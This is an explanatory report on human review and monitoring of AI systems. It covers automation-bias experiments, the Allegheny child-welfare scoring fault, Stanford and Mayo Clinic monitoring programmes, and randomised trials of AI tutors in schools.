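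Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) followed the AI's wrong advice less often. They estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before they saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved to the other side of a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of the 560. The rate must be higher when the AI was wrong, because the 560 include assessments in which it was right. Time pressure did not change how often the experts gave in to wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger.

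In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten criteria, then saw an AI judge's scores. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. If 1 score in 100 were wrong and reviewers objected at the overall rates of 44% and 10%, about 4% of their objections would be correct.

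The experts seldom acted on their disagreement. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct AI score. An expert whose own rating was right should have kept it, so these low rates are not necessarily a failure. But they show why a monitor should record reviewers' judgments of an output separately from any action they take.

Sometimes the experts lacked the knowledge to find an error. One video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI judge found the mistake.

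These studies may overstate or understate automation bias in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. But an expert at work may also have a queue of several hundred cases, which few experiments reproduce.

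### Workload, explanations and training

A reviewer may see an error and still leave it alone because correcting it takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 online workers to different versions of a task in which they checked carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI mattered most, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

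This suggests making it as easy to reject an output as to accept it. A school district could let teachers flag a faulty quiz with one click and have someone else repair it. The district would also need enough people to handle the flags, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many it would need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

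Explanations have mixed effects. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants made decisions about tutoring with different kinds of AI help. Written reasoning made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. Explanations can improve reviewers' average performance while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and explanations lead a reviewer to accept five more correct answers and two more wrong ones. The reviewer makes three fewer mistakes overall but catches two fewer of the AI's errors.

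The form of the AI's help can also shift people's criterion, or how much evidence they need, without changing their overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found this when it compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people weigh hypotheses. With the second kind, people needed about as much evidence as they did without AI. Expertise did not prevent a shift. Another option is to show the AI's answer only when the AI is confident. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice but led them to miss more cases.

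Training has to improve reviewers' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, because just making them more suspicious can lead them to reject many good outputs for each extra error they catch. In the table of criteria above, moving from the middle row to the bottom one catches 15 more errors but rejects 1,485 more good outputs. Earlier courses on spotting AI-generated images often made people more sceptical of real ones, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). In that study, intelligence analysts took a brief, expert-led course on the visual flaws in AI images. They became better at recognising real images, which greater suspicion alone would not explain.

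The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may do this with a simple notice, or design their systems so that reviewers overcorrect. Counting the errors that reviewers caught would not reveal overcorrection, because reviewers who overcorrect would catch more errors.

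### People and AI compared with either alone

A reviewer can catch some errors and still make the final results worse by overturning correct answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

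The outcome depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, with the same kind of AI assistance, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

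Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers and show the same pattern as before. People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although neither had made a significant difference in 2024. These comparisons are exploratory, and the −0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects.

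The averages cover very different tasks and measures, including speed and creative quality, so a hospital cannot use them to judge whether its own reviewers help. Review may still be worthwhile where some errors are much worse than others, for example if a radiologist lowers average accuracy slightly but catches the most dangerous mistakes.

### Child-welfare staff and faulty risk scores

An older study of real decisions gives a more favourable picture of human review. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool scored each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data.

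De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others.

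De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well.

The fault arose by accident, which makes the study more realistic than a laboratory test, but nobody randomly assigned the wrong scores or varied the working conditions. The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate, and a case can deserve investigation for reasons the model doesn't account for. Staff still investigated more than half of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory. The study is good evidence that people with independent information can correct some faulty outputs, but it cannot show which feature of the job made that possible.

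### Whether required oversight protects anyone

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a rule requiring human review can do harm. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

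If human review does not work, a rule requiring it gives officials a reason to adopt a system they would otherwise distrust and moves the blame to front-line staff. After a faulty facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

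The argument depends on how often oversight fails, and Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. But they argue that oversight can work under the conditions described at the start, which include the right information and the power to intervene. They build on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which adds that overseers must be willing to make the effort.

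The experiments give some support to these conditions. Knowledge helped the Allegheny staff, and 12 experts could not find a biology error because they lacked the necessary knowledge. Authority affects how people see their role. In the drone experiment *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash. Reviewers also need time, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. The organisation also has to assign clear responsibilities and preserve skills that staff may lose as they rely on AI.

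None of these studies tested all the conditions together, so they cannot show that meeting them is enough. But Green's demand for evidence is compatible with Gaube and colleagues' conditions. An agency could run a trial with known errors before adopting a system and publish how many its reviewers caught, how many good outputs they rejected, and how long they took.

### From one output to a trend

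Green's critique concerns a person who judges an individual output as the algorithm produces it. A hospital committee that reviews monthly error rates has a different task, and it can take days to decide and request more data. None of the experiments above tested such a committee, so the error rates they found do not apply to it.

The arithmetic of rare events still applies to a committee reviewing monthly reports. Suppose 1 report in 20 reflects a real deterioration, and the committee recognises 80% of these but also reacts to 5% of ordinary reports. Only about 46% of its interventions would be justified. The white-cell experiment suggests that adding members may not help if they all share a bias, although the students voted separately and a committee can discuss its doubts.

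A committee can also find faults that individual reviewers correct without recognising the pattern. Allegheny staff overrode faulty scores case by case, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected the fault if they had seen the data behind the scores. Someone could have compared the overrides with the underlying records to look for a common cause.

When reviewers make mistakes, a committee that relies on their reports is misinformed. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. A year later the system makes 200 errors in another 10,000 outputs, but the reviewers are busier and catch only 40% of them. The committee again sees 80 errors and has no reason to act. To notice the change, it needs to know the reviewers' catch rate, which it can measure by planting known errors among the outputs and removing them before they reach anyone else.

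## Monitoring programmes in hospitals

Two US hospital systems, Stanford Health Care and the Mayo Clinic, have published two of the most detailed accounts of AI monitoring in routine use. Both develop AI tools of their own, so their staff can read the logs and change the software, whereas hospitals that buy commercial products often cannot do either.

### Stanford's framework

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford uses. Its premise is that staff must take specific actions when a system fails to behave as intended. They monitor each system in three ways:

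- System integrity: does the software run without errors, and do changes to the hospital's other IT systems disrupt it?
- Performance: do the outputs stay accurate as medical practice changes, and the input data with it?
- Impact: does the system still benefit clinicians and patients?

A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it may run without technical faults but give wrong answers, or it may give right answers that nobody acts on.

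A monitoring plan sets out which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do. Participants in the NIST workshops had found these questions unanswered, and Stanford's plans are meant to answer them in advance. The monitoring results help determine which systems to update, modify or retire. Keyes and colleagues warn that hospitals with limited resources may struggle with the effort and cost, and that people in a large organisation often have conflicting priorities and define success differently.

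### A hospice tool, from metrics to follow-up

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) applies the three kinds of monitoring to ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets large language models read a patient's whole medical record. Stanford runs seven "automations" on it, each a fixed combination of instructions and data that performs one task. One identifies patients who may be suitable for hospice care, which aims to keep people comfortable near the end of life.

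For each new automation, clinicians label a set of test cases. Staff rerun these cases whenever a developer updates or withdraws the underlying language model. They also periodically re-extract the records of some test patients and compare them with the originals. If the records differ, the cause is a fault in data retrieval or a change in how clinicians document care, not the language model.

The metrics and results in the table come from Shah and colleagues. The last column is an invented example of the review date, responsible person and follow-up that a full plan would contain.

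| | Metric | Result | Example of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Completed jobs, errors, response times | Few errors in over 7,500 jobs across the automations | Daily; engineer on duty; repair the data feed and rerun failed jobs |
| Performance | Share of clinicians' feedback that agrees with the tool | 81% | Monthly; lead physician; below 70%, read the rejected cases and revise the instructions |
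| Impact | Share of confirmed patients whom clinicians refer to inpatient hospice care | 20% | Quarterly; head of palliative care; if it falls, ask clinicians why |

If clinicians gave feedback on 100 flagged patients, they would confirm about 81 and refer about 16, or 20% of those confirmed. The low number of referrals is not necessarily a failure, because clinicians also confirm patients who may only become suitable for a consultation later, and some confirmed patients may decline hospice care or not need it yet. The 81% confirmation rate suggests that a committee concerned about low referrals should look at what happens after a patient is flagged before it questions the tool.

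Neither figure shows how many suitable patients the tool missed. The test cases can reveal misses, but Stanford adds clinicians' feedback to them over time. If that feedback is mostly about flagged patients, the test set will become worse at finding misses. Staff could prevent this by also reviewing a random sample of patients whom the tool did not flag, as in the audit of chatbot conversations described earlier.

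Stanford estimates that the hospice tool saves about 6,570 hours of staff time a year, equal to three full-time jobs. It had difficulty putting a value on the tool's other benefits, partly because it has no dedicated hospice unit. Stanford would also need a comparison group to show how many of the referred patients would have been referred without the tool.

Different tools can need very different thresholds for the same metric. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery is meant to miss as few as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, so its target is for reviewers to confirm just 10% of its flags. For the hospice tool, 10% would be unacceptably low. Another automation, which selects patients for transfer to a unit for less severe cases, has no performance figure because Stanford introduced it before it began collecting feedback consistently.

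### A chat tool with no fixed task

ChatEHR also has a chat window in which clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025, and 1,075 people who completed the training became routine users. Nobody can prepare test cases for every possible question, so software sorts the questions by task after clinicians ask them. It classes about 30% as requests for a summary. When clinicians checked 100 questions, they agreed with the software's sorting about 70% to 74% of the time.

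Only about 5% of users rate the answers, so Stanford also uses an automated judge. The software splits each summary into short passages and, for each one, retrieves up to 200 related passages from the patient's record. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then assesses whether the record supports every fact. In 719 summaries from September to December 2025, the judge found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it.

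The average had been 2.49 in 447 summaries from the July pilot. The small fall since then is weak evidence of improvement, because the pilot had only about 150 users, and their patients and questions may have differed. Both averages also include the judge's own errors.

Users who asked for a summary of a patient's history gave a positive rating 72.6% of the time, but by the judge's count, half of all summaries contained at least two unsupported claims. Users may have overlooked these errors, considered them trivial, or rated mainly the better summaries. Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may check less as they get used to AI-generated text, and they recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. This could reveal automation bias even when users are satisfied and report no errors.

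### Mayo Clinic's 17 radiology algorithms

Mayo's radiology AI team has put 17 of its own algorithms into use since 2019. Five process images, for example by removing noise, and the other 12 help staff see or measure something, for example by outlining a kidney. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team monitors these algorithms. The team began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024.

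| When | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| Daily | Automatic emails warn IT staff of crashes and high memory use. Users report errors through the hospital's ticket system. |
| Weekly | Dashboards and control charts show how often each algorithm ran and failed. Software compares scanner settings and patients' characteristics with earlier data, and raises an alert for a new scanner model or a value outside the previous range. |
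| Yearly | A review of each algorithm, which the radiology AI committee requires, combines all these data with feedback from users. |

Measuring how much doctors use an algorithm proved surprisingly difficult. The number of runs overstates use, because software processes many images automatically and nobody may look at the results. Four algorithms send their results to a viewer in which radiologists can accept them, reject them or send them back for correction, but these responses can miss some use because radiologists can also read a result without pressing anything. Radiologists' reports can miss some too, since a radiologist may use a sharpened image without mentioning it. Mayo therefore tracks several measures, each with a different bias.

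The number of runs is still useful for checking whether images reach the algorithm. It fell to zero for two algorithms. One maps nerve pathways in brain scans, and its routing software selected images by a text description that had since changed. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change in the hospital's technical systems had cut it off from its images. Neither model had become less accurate. A monitor that scored only output accuracy would have had no outputs to score and might have raised no alarm.

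| Algorithm | Signal | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve pathways | Weekly runs fell to zero | Changed image description | Staff ran it on request, then updated the routing rules |
| Prostate outline | Weekly runs fell to zero | Changed technical systems | Mayo retired it, because another model in use could do the job |
| Body composition | Far more interactions in the viewer than usual | A new user clicked on its results by mistake | Staff explained the viewer to the user and improved the training material |
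| Arteries of the neck and brain | More crashes and error tickets | Large images with thin slices, often from new scanners | Routing rules now exclude such images, and the team began work on a new model |
| Fusion of PET scans with CT or MR images | Comments in the yearly review | Users wanted it to work with more radioactive tracers | Mayo made the extension a priority |

A total across all algorithms would have hidden the first two failures. The body-composition algorithm accounts for about 8,200 of the roughly 10,400 weekly runs, while the nerve-pathway algorithm averages 29. At that average, a week with no runs is practically impossible by chance. But three algorithms run only three or four times a week. If cases arrive independently, an algorithm that averages three runs a week will have none in about one week in 20. For these algorithms, staff would do better to check directly that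 suitable images still arrive.

The artery algorithm shows why a team may need both individual reports and a periodic review. Specialists finished a case in a median of 19 minutes when the algorithm worked, compared with 44 minutes when it crashed and they had to start from scratch. They reported the crashes, but each case looked different, and the pattern became clear only when the team compared all the failures in the yearly review. The causes were image size and slice thickness. Most of the failed images came from new photon-counting CT scanners, but the algorithm also worked on many images from these scanners. It often ran for over an hour on the largest images before crashing, so excluding them saved time even though specialists then had to outline those arteries themselves. The share of failures had been rising for much of 2024, and the team might have found the pattern sooner with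 a review every three months.

For three algorithms, specialists correct the AI's outlines as part of their normal work, and Mayo stores the corrected versions. These serve as labels and take almost no extra work to collect. They are imperfect because a specialist who starts from the AI's outline may leave small errors in place.

Before 2024, radiologists were often the first to notice missing results. Cook and colleagues report that the team can now find such problems itself. They do not say how much sooner it finds them, how many alerts were false, or whether any patient's care improved. The episodes are good evidence that simple counts can reveal faults in a working hospital, but the team that built the algorithms also chose which episodes to describe.

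Mayo's staff decided on each response after they had found the cause. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a more fixed procedure. When a model breaches its limits, the hospital tests it again in a silent trial and, if the problem remains, returns to an earlier version. That procedure suits a faulty update but would not have helped with Mayo's new scanners, since an older model would probably have had the same difficulty with the images.

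### Stable performance and a change in one blood test

Monitoring can also show that a system needs no repair. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Schinkel and colleagues of a model intended to reduce unnecessary blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood. The researchers tracked the model's performance in real time, along with the share of cultures that were positive or contaminated, the number of admissions and the mix of patients. They used the results to judge whether the model needed recalibration. Its performance stayed stable although the clinical context changed.

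Clinicians in that study did not see the model's predictions, so the predictions could not influence care and distort the results. In live use, doctors might stop ordering cultures for patients with a low predicted risk, which would leave the hospital without labels for those patients.

The smallest decline the data could have revealed also matters. Suppose a hospital evaluates a model on 1,000 cultures every three months, and 100 of them are positive. If the AUROC is 0.80, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.75 to 0.85, so a fall to 0.77 could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

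Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which patients with chronic diseases will go into hospital within a year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk. The model uses 48 pieces of information about patients. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), software monitoring these inputs found in mid-2023 that the values of one blood test, for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, had shifted. Researchers then simulated the shift's effect on predictions by running the model on past data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction.

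An early warning from the inputs was particularly valuable because Clalit would otherwise have had to wait up to a year for the outcomes that could reveal a decline in accuracy. But the simulation only compares two sets of predictions, so it cannot show that any patient missed a nurse's call and became ill as a result.

### False positives and a probable case of automation bias

Rohren and colleagues (2025), whose study El Arab and colleagues also review, monitored a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. They used radiologists' reports to find errors, and experts adjudicated disputed findings. False positives varied with the scanner's manufacturer and with artifacts, which are marks on an image that don't correspond to anything in the body.

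Because of such differences, a hospital's overall error rate can change even if the tool does not. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 2% of normal scans from one make of scanner and 6% from another. If the second make's share of scans rises from 20% to 60%, the overall false-positive rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%. A chart of the overall rate would show the rise, but staff would need separate figures for each make to find its cause.

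The study also documented one probable case of automation bias. It is hard to be certain, because records from ordinary work rarely establish why a radiologist agreed with a tool. One case is also too few to estimate how often automation bias occurs.

Even so, it points to a weakness in any monitoring that treats radiologists' reports as labels. If a tool wrongly flags 100 scans and radiologists accept ten of those flags, the reports will show only 90 of the false positives. The monitor will count the other ten as successes, although these are the errors most likely to affect treatment. Finding them requires a second reader to review some of the scans on which the tool and the radiologist agree, without seeing either's conclusion.

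### How strong the evidence is

El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and screened 628 unique records. Eighteen studies met their criteria, but only a few followed an AI system in live use. The rest included silent trials, simulations, tests of models on data from other hospitals, and studies of governance. The 18 studies came from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Australia and China, and focused heavily on radiology.

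The emphasis on radiology may make monitoring look easier than it is in other departments. Radiology departments already store their images digitally with details of the scanner, and a radiologist normally writes a report on each one. A tool that advises nurses on a ward may leave no comparable record. Studies from well-equipped hospitals in rich countries also cannot show whether a hospital with few engineers could run the same programme.

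The review excluded preprints and did not search hospitals' own reports, so it may have missed accounts such as Stanford's. But an earlier review that did search preprints and other unpublished material, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), had much the same result. It found 39 sources that described specific monitoring methods. Two-thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in clinical practice, and few explained the choice of method.

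El Arab and colleagues found no prospective trial that compared one way of monitoring with another, or with no monitoring. Accounts such as Mayo's can show that monitoring detects faults, but not that patients do better because of it, since nobody knows how long the same faults would have lasted otherwise. For example, radiologists would presumably have noticed eventually, without monitoring, that the nerve-pathway images had stopped arriving.

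A trial could randomly assign hospitals to a full monitoring programme or to their usual checks, then compare how quickly the two groups found and repaired faults. The trial would have to be large because serious faults are rare and differ from one another. Planting harmless faults, such as a test image with the wrong description, would give researchers more events to compare.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

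The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital IT. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installation, and 58% (about 41% of all US hospitals) did so for all or most of them.

At another 18% of the hospitals with predictive AI, the respondent did not know whether anyone checked the models, even though the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's IT. This may be partly because about three-quarters of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluation. Two-thirds named a special AI committee or task force and 60% named department heads, while only 41% named IT staff.

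About half of the hospitals replied to the survey, and the 79% probably covers very different practices, from an annual check of one model to everything Mayo does. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions used improvised methods. One senior informatics doctor recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then settled on checking each tool at least once a year. Another participant described checking, some time after installation, whether a tool's overall performance still matched the published figures. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) likewise reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, not automated dashboards. Fang and colleagues state that most AI systems in use in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

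The 2024 figures on monitoring cover only predictive AI, and many hospitals have since adopted generative AI. Using the 2025 survey, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that the share of hospitals with generative AI had risen from 32% to 77% in a year, and that 73% used it to write notes from recordings of consultations. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from outside companies other than their records supplier, and only 29% had developed any themselves.

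Methods for monitoring these tools are less settled. A note can be accurate but leave out a symptom, or be complete but too long to read, and an AUROC measures neither problem. According to *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, staff there began by reviewing published measures and chose by consensus a first set that was feasible or addressed immediate concerns such as safety, equity and effects on workflow. They piloted the process on the health system's note-writing tool.

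### Cost and staffing

Few published figures show how much work monitoring takes. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports one from Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, who says that an audit of two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. That is only about three hours a week, so much of the time probably went on waiting for data, meetings or approvals, and hiring more analysts would not necessarily have made the audit much faster.

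Hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of nine uses. If each use involved one model and each model took as long to audit as Stanford's, one round of audits would take about 520 hours, or a quarter of a full-time employee's year. This does not include daily monitoring, repairs or the time of the clinicians who label cases.

Clinicians' time can cost more than the AI itself. Stanford pays about $1,500 a month for the language models behind its chat tool, or about $4,500 for three months. If doctors had spent ten minutes checking each of the 719 summaries, three months of checking would have taken about 120 hours. It would have cost about $14,400 at the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for a doctor's time. Comparing a summary with years of records could easily take longer than ten minutes.

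Whether this is affordable depends on the benefits, which are also uncertain. Shah and colleagues value the time that the chat tool saves at about $2.2 million a year. This assumes that each of about 300 daily questions saves ten minutes, which they did not measure. If the true saving is five minutes, the value halves. They acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work. By their estimate, the tool's value would cover a good deal of monitoring, but most of that value is saved time, which does not appear in the budget that pays the monitoring staff.

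Failing to monitor can harm patients. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts doctors to discuss treatment wishes with them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Scientific American, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, a decline staff discovered in a routine check. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the decline, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation a patient needed. Some of those patients may have had chemotherapy they would have declined.

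Small hospitals are the least able to pay for such checks. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Larger and system-owned hospitals were also more likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own patients. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) name this difference in capacity as one of four main gaps in US oversight of hospital AI in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. When he led the Food and Drug Administration, Robert Califf said he did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

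IHI advises hospitals to be explicit about what they can reasonably require. It says they should at least specify how often monitoring takes place, which metrics to report and in what format, and the thresholds at which the hospital formally reconsiders whether to keep the tool. A small hospital could write these requirements into its contract with a vendor, but it would still need someone on its own staff to read the reports and notice if they stopped coming.

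## Trials and evaluations in schools and public agencies

An AI system can work as its developers specified and still fail to serve the goal for which a school or agency adopted it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which 75 randomly chosen students could use AI support before the other 78. Most of the first group used the chatbot, and while only they had access, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On an exam taken without AI, they did no better, and the best estimate was 2.47 points lower, with a 95% interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher. A department that tracked logins and homework scores would have concluded that the system was working. It did improve homework, but the scores would have misled a department that wanted students to learn to write proofs themselves.

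Activity counts can make a program look less or more effective than it is. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, those with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately, so a dashboard that counted questions would have shown a decline. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), adding an in-person tutor to keep children on an AI literacy platform raised their engagement by 71% to 80%, but their reading did not improve. Among children without a tutor, those who used the platform at all averaged only two to five minutes a week, so even a large percentage rise amounted to very little reading.

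To find out whether a system serves a goal, evaluators have to measure the goal itself and estimate what would have happened without the system. A randomised trial uses a comparison group to make that estimate.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers published three large trials of AI tutors in 2026, with very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers remedial mathematics in Tennessee. Liu and colleagues ran the third trial at the University of Maryland. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' results are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

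| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 schools | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| What researchers assigned at random | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning, in half of mathematics lessons | Khan Academy exercises with the AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions | A study assistant on the course website |
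| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Use | 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours | 96% of students in the second year's usage data messaged the tutor at least once | 15% of students used it |
| Effect | +0.26 SD on a mathematics test | +0.06 SD a year on a mathematics test | −0.37 SD in final grades, among sections of the same course |

In a trial in Sierra Leone, classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, 97.4% of messages were on topic, and students seldom tried to get direct answers. These usage figures are excellent, but they don't measure whether students learned more than they would have in ordinary lessons. Comparison with classrooms that didn't have Gemini ruled out no gain, but only narrowly, since the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. An outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini, an important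 safeguard because Google helped run the trial of its own product.

The tests also showed, as the logs could not, that students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The gain rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of starting ability. If that relation is a straight line, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 SD, while one the same distance above gained about 0.45. A ministry that wanted to help students who had fallen behind would have good reason to change the lessons, even if it was pleased with the average gain.

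The gain comes from the whole lesson, not just the AI. Teachers wrote the starting prompts, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class discussed the results afterwards. Teachers in the control classrooms had the same training but did not necessarily use this lesson format, so the trial cannot show how much Gemini itself contributed.

In Tennessee, too, a district would have found the headline figures more reassuring than the detailed logs. Students in the grades with Khanmigo practised for about 30 minutes a week, close to the amount the developer recommends. But the median student messaged the tutor on just a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages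 such as "idk".

The programme still had some effect relative to the comparison group. The estimated gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second, although the difference between the years could be due to chance. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different practice software, so the trial compared two kinds of remedial teaching. To assess whether the AI was responsible for the gain, Oreopoulos and Low compared it with earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 SD in their trial, compared with earlier estimates of 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. Well-organised practice could therefore explain the whole gain, although the tutor may have helped some of the students who used it.

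Dashboards that cover only current users can also understate progress when people leave because they have improved. Students in Tennessee left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough, and 40% of those in the analysis had left by the last term. Suppose half of a group starts at the 20th percentile and half at the 30th, for an average of 25. Everyone gains five points, and students leave when they reach the 33rd percentile. The stronger half leaves and the remaining students average 25, so the dashboard shows no progress even though every student improved. Oreopoulos and Low avoided this problem by keeping students in the analysis after they left the sessions.

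Including students who left the programme makes the average effect smaller, because they no longer receive the tutoring. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, instead emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD, which is roughly the second-year effect divided by 0.61, the share of students still taking part. This figure estimates the effect on a student who participates all year, and it will be too high if students continue to benefit after they leave. A district that wants to know what it will gain by assigning whole grades to the programme should use the smaller figure.

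### Lower grades in classes that hardly used the tool

The Maryland trial is the hardest of the three to explain. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, an account in the Romanian press, a comparison of 1,353 students found that final grades were 4.12 points lower out of 100 in classes with the assistant than in other classes of the same course. Across all 2,379 students, the estimated drop was 2.88 points and not statistically significant. Comparing classes within the same course removes differences in difficulty between courses but leaves fewer classes to compare. Final grades can also depend on how strictly an instructor marks, so the trial is weaker evidence about learning than it would have been with a common exam.

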